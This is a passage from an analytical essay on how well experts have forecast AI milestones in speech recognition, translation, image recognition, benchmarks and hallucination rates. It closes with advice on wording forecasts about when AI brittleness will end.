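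The same institute later reviewed 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Its staff looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, asked experts about the unclear cases, and had specialists make the final decisions. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) again gives a success rate of about 70%.

These reviews are a weak test of whether experts underestimate progress, because the panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones. Yokoo explains that the actual year was often hard to determine. But the experts evidently erred in both directions. Of the 1,149 topics from 1992, nearly a third had not come true even partly after 17 years, while 13 had come true more than five years early. Of the topics that experts expected to come true only after the 20-year review, 20–30% had already come true at least partly by then.

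The panels could also be very generous. One of the 13 topics was "artificial intelligence technology" that mimics how the brain thinks, which experts had forecast for 2017. In 2009, three years before neural networks became the dominant method in image recognition, the panel judged that this had partly happened.

The published summaries contain almost no verdicts on speech, translation or images. Yokoo discusses only one speech topic, programming a computer by voice, which experts in 1977 expected in 1996. The panel ruled that this had not happened, since few people needed it. Programmers can now dictate instructions to AI coding tools, so a panel might decide differently today.

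Other Japanese documents gave dates for speech translation that were too early. ATR, a telecommunications research institute, opened a laboratory for translating telephones in 1986 and estimated in the late 1980s that the work would take fifteen years. That implied the early 2000s, more than a decade before Skype Translator. When DARPA's GALE programme was new, a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office, *言語の壁を乗り越える音声コミュニケーション技術の実現*, aimed for ordinary travellers to get by in Japanese, English and Chinese almost without difficulty within five years, and for business conversations in many languages within ten. Senda (2018), in *Multilingual Speech Translation*, wrote that people still could not talk freely with everyone regardless of language.

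ATR and the Cabinet Office were describing projects that needed funding, and optimistic dates help to win it. Moore's respondents had no project to sell in the survey, and most answered anonymously. This may partly explain why their dates for translating telephones were so much later.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence that their forecasts are right. A German ministry repeated the 1992 survey, and Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara found only small differences between the dates that Japanese and German experts gave, but both groups may have shared the same assumptions. Consulting colleagues can also make experts more cautious. In *第10回科学技術予測調査「分野別科学技術予測」の詳細分析*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the questions in a later Japanese survey changed the median date for about a fifth of the topics, usually making it two or three years later.

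### Dates that kept their distance

One explanation for the misses is that people choose a distance from the present instead of a date. To test this, divide the change in the predicted year by the number of years between surveys:

drift = (new predicted year − old predicted year) / years between surveys

If people stick to a date, the drift is 0. If they always answer "in 20 years", it is 1. A negative drift means that the predicted date has moved closer to the present than the passage of time alone would bring it. For matching the average human transcriber, the medians give:

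1997 to 2009: (2035 − 2020) / 12 = 1.25

2009 to 2021: (2030 − 2035) / 12 ≈ −0.4

The medians in Moore and Marxer allow the same calculation for other statements. The average excludes two statements that were nearly jokes, one about the end of speech research and the other about hoarseness.

| Statement | 1997 to 2009 | 2009 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the average transcriber | 1.25 | −0.4 |
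| Automatic, pervasive TV captions | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Public proceedings transcribed automatically | 0.8 | 0 |
| Airline booking by voice is the norm | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| Ten minutes on the phone without noticing it's a machine | 0 | −1.7 |
| Average of ten statements | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Until 2009, the predicted dates moved later by almost a year for each year that passed. After that they barely moved on average, partly because the predicted date for the telephone conversation moved 20 years earlier. Without that statement, the later average is a delay of 0.3 years per year. The idea that forecasters always place milestones the same number of years away therefore fits the first twelve years well but the next twelve poorly.

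The AI Impacts surveys fall in between. Between 2016 and 2022, their median forecast moved three years later, a drift of 0.5 years per year. Alexander compares this with Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always place transformative AI about 30 years away. He suggests that people choose 30 years because it sounds hard but not impossible, and because they will probably have retired before anyone can check.

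This habit affects which forecasters look pessimistic. Someone who always answers "in 20 years" will predict too early a date until 20 years before the event, and too late a date after that. If machines matched human transcribers in 2016, Moore's 1997 respondents came closer than the later ones mainly because they answered earliest. Alexander thinks a similar effect made the 2016 survey look more accurate. Its respondents placed moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, and several turned out to be about that far away. When people gave similar answers in 2022, some of the tasks were only months away.

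Forecast dates have also slipped in fields other than AI. Japanese experts surveyed in 1977 expected a treatment that stops cancer from spreading to be available by 1993, while those surveyed in 1992 expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel. The forecast therefore drifted by 0.9 to 1.2 years for each year that passed. Between the 1971 and 1992 surveys, the expected date for an integrated traffic control system in large cities moved from 1983 to 2003, a drift of 0.95 years per year.

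It can also be reasonable for a forecast to stay the same number of years away. Suppose a problem needs a breakthrough that has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then about 23 years, and if nothing has happened twelve years later, it is still about 23 years. Speech researchers in 2009 had just seen several years of almost no progress on recognizing telephone conversations, so they had little reason to think the milestones were closer. But the constant wait doesn't explain why they thought human-level accuracy was 26 years away instead of 10.

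### Extrapolating from the current method

Speech forecasters probably erred in part because they expected to keep using hidden Markov models, which were improving slowly. In 2003, 41% of Moore's respondents thought most speech recognisers would never completely stop using them. Karpathy made a similar mistake about CIFAR-10 in 2011.

The same weakness appeared in biology. Just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, Japanese experts forecast that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. The experts of 1971 had expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000, so the older forecast was again better. Yokoo concludes that Delphi surveys are poorly suited to predicting breakthroughs, because a median can hide a minority who expect one.

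A forecast can also be too optimistic because it assumes a particular method. In the 1992 survey, experts expected international ISDN, a digital version of the telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004. It never did, because another technology replaced it. Panels gave this kind of reason for about 30% of the failed topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. The experts had often correctly predicted what people would want to do, but not the technology they would use to do it.

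Forecasts improved after researchers switched to neural networks but did not become accurate, so the old method explains only part of the error. By 2015 few of Moore's respondents still thought that hidden Markov models would survive indefinitely, but the median date for human-level accuracy had moved only five years earlier. In 2022 many machine learning researchers worked with neural networks every day, but researchers as a group still predicted dates that were too late for transcription and, under the generous ruling, for both image tasks.

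Forecasters may have underestimated how much more training data companies would use. Whisper, for example, differed from earlier systems mainly in how much audio OpenAI trained it on. But extrapolating from the growth of resources is not reliable either. Kurzweil relied heavily on the growth of computing power, and the date he predicted for translating telephones was 5 to 15 years too early.

Extrapolation from the current method is therefore a good explanation for the pessimism of 2003 and 2009, but it only partly explains later forecasts. It doesn't explain the optimistic forecasts of the 1990s.

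### Expecting adoption to follow feasibility

Most of those optimistic forecasts concerned adoption, and the wording of the surveys was often clear about this. For airline reservations, respondents had to estimate when voice booking would be "the norm". They probably understood that this meant adoption rather than feasibility, and assumed that most travellers would soon book by voice once machines could take the bookings, but they didn't foresee online booking.

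Between 2015 and 2021, speech researchers' median date for when people would do most mobile phone searches by voice moved from 2025 to 2042, a drift of 2.8 years per calendar year, although speech recognition had improved greatly. Their date for matching a human transcriber stayed at 2030. With only 21 respondents in 2021, the exact drift means little, but the researchers clearly did not expect people to talk to their phones more just because the technology had improved.

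Confusing a working product with widespread use can also make a forecast too late. The survey described translating telephones that "allow two people across the globe to speak to each other", and one working product would meet that description. A respondent who pictured people everywhere using them would have given a much later date. This may explain some of the 16-year gap between the 2003 median and Skype Translator. It can't explain the forecasts for transcription accuracy, because accuracy doesn't depend on how many people use a system.

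Experts may have some idea in advance of which technologies people will not want. In the Japanese surveys, experts tended to have given lower importance ratings to topics that later failed for lack of demand. These failures included programming by voice and electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast signal. In 1987, experts expected such newspapers to be in wide use by 2001.

### A rising bar

People also seem to expect more of a system before accepting that it has reached a milestone. Windows had included dictation since 2007, but respondents in 2021 gave 2020 as the year when more than half of new PCs had it. They presumably counted only dictation that worked well. Respondents in 2015 placed translating telephones and automatic captions well in the future, although Skype Translator and YouTube's captions already existed.

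Respondents may have raised their standards as machines improved, or they may always have meant something harder and only noticed how loose the wording was when a system met it without doing what they had in mind. The statement on accuracy requires only that machines equal "the average (individual) human transcriber". It does not mention noise, accents or meetings, so the surveys can't show which of these conditions the respondents of 1997 had in mind.

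Higher standards are sometimes justified. ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in unusual positions exposed a weakness that did not show up in ImageNet scores. But machines had still passed Karpathy's score on ImageNet.

When a goal in Japan's surveys comes within reach, the organisers often write a more demanding topic for the next survey, or move from developing a technology to putting it into widespread use. For example, panels judged that Japan had largely achieved the emergency medical system that experts had forecast since 1971. The 2009 survey asked about an emergency care system that could adapt to regional differences, which experts expected in 2021. Because the new topic has its own wording, the assessment of the old forecast need not change.

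Later raising the standard for a milestone changes how people score a forecast, but it doesn't explain why the forecaster chose the wrong year. Eleven of the 28 verdicts in the table depend on which standard is applied. Three of those, for the 1997 forecast of transcription accuracy and the 2009 and 2015 forecasts of captions, switch from late to early.

### Which forecasts people remember

Speech, translation and image recognition are an unrepresentative set of tasks. People study old forecasts about them because machines eventually became good at all three, so those forecasts are more likely to look too pessimistic. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also predicted that machines would fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, and handle telephone banking as well as human staff by 2022. Alexander judged in 2023 that neither had happened. Expert forecasts about household robots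 might well look too optimistic.

Forecasts also become famous for being wrong. Four in the table survive mainly as anecdotes: Karpathy's limit on CIFAR-10, the xkcd cartoon, Efros's bet and Hinton's remark about radiologists. Under the generous ruling, excluding them leaves 11 late, 7 right and 6 early, almost the same balance as before. Under the strict ruling, it leaves 4 late, 4 right, 12 early and 4 open. So these anecdotes don't determine the result, although a reader who knew only the first two would conclude that everyone had underestimated progress.

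The table slightly understates how often forecasters were right, because it leaves out two cautious forecasts that came true. Bell Labs predicted that no computer would converse with everyone on all topics by 2001, and Wilpon predicted that mass-market services based on unrestricted speech were decades away. The table omits them because neither gives a year in which something would happen.

Another selection effect hides pessimism, because survey organisers ask less about a field when they lose interest in it. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all of Japan's Delphi surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 (a chip that could understand emotions) and none in 2010, then 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Their search would miss topics on speech or images that do not use the term, but the organisers had evidently lost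 interest in AI by 2010, two years before the breakthrough on ImageNet. Had they asked about it then, experts might well have given dates that were much too late. Moore's 2009 survey is valuable partly because he kept asking the same questions when the field was at its gloomiest.

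## What does the record say about predicting the end of current brittleness?

People who ask when AI will stop making strange mistakes often get an answer to a different question: when its average score will match a person's. A system can match people on average and stay brittle for years, because unusual inputs barely affect an average. Suppose that 95% of the recordings a speech recogniser receives are ordinary and 5% are unusual, and that it gets 99% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the unusual ones right:

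(0.95 × 99%) + (0.05 × 60%) ≈ 97%

If engineers halve the system's failures on unusual recordings, the average rises by only one point, to 98%. Someone who follows only the average would hardly notice this improvement and might never have noticed the problem.

### How long reliability lagged behind average scores

The rulings on transcription, translation and image recognition give a rough idea of the delay between the two.

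| | Matched people on a standard test | Coped with harder inputs | Still failing, or not shown to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 2016 (telephone calls) | 2024 (accented English in noise) | Distant microphones, disordered speech |
| Translation | 2018 (single sentences of Chinese news) | 2025 at the latest (whole documents, English to Chinese) | Languages with little training text |
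| Images | 2015 (ImageNet) | 2021 (odd angles, drawings) | Deliberately altered pictures |

Based on these dates, the delay was 8 years for transcription, up to 7 for translation and 6 for images. For the inputs in the last column, it has already lasted 10 years for transcription, 8 for translation and 11 for images.

Other reasonable choices of date change these figures a lot. Machines did not match the best of five trained people on ImageNet until about 2020, and counting from then cuts the delay for images to about a year. Translation from English to German probably reached parity in 2019, a year after Microsoft's announcement about single sentences. The 2021 date for images is also generous, because although CLIP did almost as well on ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects as on ImageNet, it still got 28% of them wrong.

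The delays also ended for much the same reason, which was training on large amounts of varied data. OpenAI trained CLIP and Whisper on huge collections of pictures and audio from the internet, and the language models that now translate whole documents learned from enormous amounts of text. The delays therefore mostly show how long it took companies to start training this way, and a fault that more data doesn't fix could last much longer.

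### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level. The third test asks a system to recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth measures resistance to deliberately altered images. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. These were the results for the first year:

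| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters' predictions were far too low on MATH and MMLU, where the results fell outside their 90% confidence ranges. Their predictions were too high only on altered images.

The MATH result depended on the question's closing date. Google researchers published the 50.3% score on the day the question closed, and the previous best was about 7%. If Steinhardt had chosen 29 June, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. But they underestimated progress over longer periods. They expected 21% by mid-2023, when the actual score was 69.6%. They expected 52% by mid-2025, and by 2025 models scored over 97% on a 500-problem version of the test.

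The altered images come from CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures that Karpathy once classified by hand. An attacker may change the brightness of each colour in every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, which people can barely see. A program then searches for the changes most likely to fool the network:

accuracy under attack = share of pictures that the network still gets right after every attack

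A better attack can only lower this figure, so published scores are upper limits. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this test, a network trained in the usual way gets 94.8% of the pictures right before the attack and none afterwards. Training networks on altered pictures can help them resist, and researchers achieved the scores in the contest this way.

RobustBench also shows how slow progress was. The best score in June 2022 was still one published in March 2021, five months before the contest began. The forecast of 70.4% came true about a year late, when a 2023 paper reported 70.7%. As of April 2026 the record was 73.7%, from a 2024 paper whose network got 93.7% right without an attack. RobustBench reports that on a similar test with 100 categories instead of ten, the best network fell from 75.2% to 42.7% under attack.

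This is an extreme test of brittleness, since nobody comes across such pictures by accident. The record may have stood for two years partly because researchers lost interest in the test. But the comparison within the contest is unusually well controlled, because forecasters from the same platform answered at the same time. They underestimated progress in knowledge and reasoning and overestimated progress in robustness.

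A year later, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU in *AI forecasting two years in*. He had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and both outcomes fell near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. He ranked the AI experts in a large 2022 tournament next, then the tournament's superforecasters (people with excellent records on other topics), and the Hypermind forecasters last. In 2022 the Hypermind median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%.

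He had previously thought that experts were worse than professional forecasters, but now suspected that he had been comparing the forecasters' careful predictions with experts' casual remarks. Hypermind's forecasters were also at a disadvantage because the website limited how wide a range they could give. The experts' lead did not extend to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the same tournament, on AI and other risks, and found that experts and superforecasters did equally well.

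### Forecasts that hallucinations would disappear

Chatbots sometimes state invented facts with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against it. According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Marcus then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong 20% of the time.

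Other technology leaders made similar forecasts that year. OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience in New Delhi that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the problem was not fixable. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus says LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman offered to bet him any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months, then turned down a $100,000 wager.

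Hoffman's forecast, if Marcus remembers it correctly, was plainly wrong. The others are harder to score, because the result depends on what one asks the chatbot. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't have the right one:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + admissions of not knowing)

In June 2026 the rates of five leading models ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 86%, according to *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on a revised version of the test, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, as Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports. If a model gets 45% of the questions right, these rates imply very different numbers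 of false answers:

With a 4.2% rate: 55% × 0.042 ≈ 2% of all questions

With an 86% rate: 55% × 0.86 ≈ 47% of all questions

Suleyman's forecast therefore came true only on a generous reading. By 2025, chatbots probably got less than 20% of everyday questions wrong, but on easy enough questions this may already have been true when he made the forecast. When several leading models couldn't answer a hard question correctly in mid-2026, they still usually made up an answer. Altman was right that the problem would be much smaller, at least for the best models, but wrong that people would stop talking about it.

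Bender's claim that the problem is unfixable can't be scored, because she gave no date or level. A rate of 4.2% suggests companies can greatly reduce the problem. But she also predicted that as models improved, the remaining mistakes would be in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice them. Invented legal citations fit this description. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. Many more lawyers were probably using AI by then, so the increase doesn't mean the models got worse.

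A newer test measures whether models get easy questions right every time. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published the results of Humanity's First Exam, on which the best model scored 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Such a test is much stricter than it sounds. If a model has a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of being right 100 times in a row is:

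0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

This model would get an almost perfect score on an ordinary test, but a company that uses it to handle 100,000 simple requests a day should expect about 100 mistakes.

### Do forecasters still underestimate progress?

Four recent reviews give different answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, worked with two other groups to score forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of those with professional or academic experience of AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts on five tests:

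| Test | Score when people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the forecasts mostly accurate. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents did worse on revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised total of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

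The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other experts was too cautious. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so chance may have played a part.

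The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 are more relevant to reliability. The research group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the figure doubled once a year, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

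Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on very hard mathematics by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. The median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

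The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had the opposite experience with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario would take 16 months. The scenario was still closer to what happened than most forecasts.

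Much of the disagreement comes from who was forecasting. People who already expected very fast progress were about right or too optimistic, while broader groups of experts were too cautious. The pace of progress also changed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that three *AI 2027* authors moved their dates for superhuman AI programmers later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. At the time, the AI Futures Project attributed the earlier dates to AI improving at programming faster than its staff had expected. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey Epoch AI reviewed, but *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that one of her January 2026 forecasts already looked too cautious by March.

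Many of the forecasts Todd checked were for the end of 2026 or later, so by October they could already have proved too low but not too high. This probably makes the overall results look more one-sided than they are, though it can't explain errors as large as the one in mathematics. Underestimation was also less obvious a few years ago. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions in its review of Metaculus forecasts. That analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected too much progress.

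Almost all of this evidence concerns average scores or revenue. METR's 80% measure comes closer to measuring reliability, but it still allows one failure in five.

### The argument from past underestimation

The speech researchers of 2009 and 2015 did not expect machines to transcribe as well as people until the 2030s, yet machines matched professionals on a standard test in 2016. AI has since also progressed faster than most experts expected in mathematics and programming. Some people conclude that current faults will also end sooner than experts expect. Written out in full, the argument is:

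1. Experts have usually expected AI milestones later than they happened.
2. Experts still make this mistake.
3. They make it about brittleness as well as about average scores.
4. Experts have said when brittleness will end.
5. So brittleness will end before the dates they give.

The record only partly supports the claim that experts usually predicted milestones too late. Most of the older forecasts that missed were too late if passing one standard test counts as success, but too early if machines have to meet the broadest reasonable reading of the forecast. The broader reading fits the end of brittleness better, which requires success on inputs that a standard test leaves out. On that reading, the record suggests that experts' dates are, if anything, too early.

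A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that most of those early forecasts concerned adoption, which depends on people's habits. Without the adoption forecasts, early and late misses are equally common even on the strict reading. But an even split is no reason to expect brittleness to end ahead of schedule.

There is better evidence that experts still underestimate progress, at least in mathematics and programming, but it is hard to know how much to correct for this. Experts read about their past mistakes, and the respondents Epoch AI studied were about right on most tests. Anyone who moves such forecasters' dates earlier may be correcting an error that the forecasters have already corrected.

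Forecasters also tend to expect solutions to hard problems a fixed number of years away, so their dates turn out too late only when the solution is already near. Anyone who says experts are now too pessimistic about brittleness is therefore assuming that its end is near, which is what they need to prove.

The weakest step is inferring brittleness from average scores. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters were too pessimistic about average scores and too optimistic about brittleness. The technology leaders who promised an end to hallucinations were also too optimistic, unless their promises are judged by a loose standard.

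The best counterargument is that robustness has sometimes improved very quickly. CLIP nearly closed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet within two years of ObjectNet's release. The lowest hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience figures fell from 28% to 4.2% between June and November 2026, although the models and the version of the test differed. Experts also underestimated how soon AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Companies now have strong commercial reasons to make their models reliable, whereas there was no commercial demand for networks that could resist altered pictures of things like frogs and trucks. Some well-known faults will therefore probably disappear earlier than most experts think.

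Even so, fixing some well-known faults is much easier than ending brittleness altogether. Suppose there are ten kinds of failure, and each has an 80% chance of being gone by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are gone is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

In practice one advance often fixes several faults, so the true chance would be higher than 11%, though still no more than 80%. There may also be kinds of failure that nobody has noticed. Whisper, for example, introduced a new kind by producing fluent sentences that nobody had said.

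Experts have rarely said when brittleness will end. Most have given dates only for particular tasks or scores, so there is no expert date for the end of brittleness that one could move forward. The best-known forecasts that a fault would vanish by a given date come from people who run or invest in AI companies, and those forecasts were mostly too early.

The argument works better for a specific fault that someone measures regularly and that companies are trying to fix. If a broad panel of experts expects such a fault to last until 2032, for example, it is reasonable to guess a somewhat earlier date. The record does not support making the same adjustment to a forecast for the end of all brittleness.

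### How to state a forecast about brittleness

Many of the disputes over these forecasts could have been avoided with clearer wording. Anyone who makes a forecast about a current fault should follow a few rules:

- State the inputs and the highest acceptable failure rate. Marcus learned that Suleyman meant 20% only after offering him a bet.
- Set a minimum for each kind of input instead of an average over all of them, since a good average can hide a complete failure on whispers or dysarthria.
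- Say which people the machine has to match, and test them on the same inputs. People also fail on badly damaged recordings, so a standard of no errors would never be met.
- Use new test material that the companies have not seen. Otherwise they may fix the test without fixing the fault.
- Say which tools the system may use. In 2023 a model that could run its own computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the result did not count because the human test-takers had no calculators.
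- Give probabilities for several dates, including the chance that the fault is still there after the last one. A single date can look badly wrong because of one result, as happened with MATH in June 2022.
- Choose a level that would change a decision. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) complains that forecasting questions about AI have rarely had this connection. A court, for example, needs to know when it can stop paying someone to check transcripts.

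"Speech recognition will be reliable by 2030" breaks nearly all of these rules. A better forecast would give the probability that by 31 December 2030 at least one publicly sold recogniser makes no more errors than a professional transcriber on each of five kinds of English recording: office meetings with one distant microphone, whispers, children reading aloud, speakers with dysarthria and damaged radio messages. The organisers would collect the recordings during 2030 and keep them private, and the transcribers could replay them as often as they liked. The forecaster would also give probabilities for the end of 2028 and 2035, and a separate probability that a recogniser matches the transcribers on average across the five kinds, rather than on each one. The difference between the average and each-kind probabilities would show how much of the forecaster's optimism depends on averaging.
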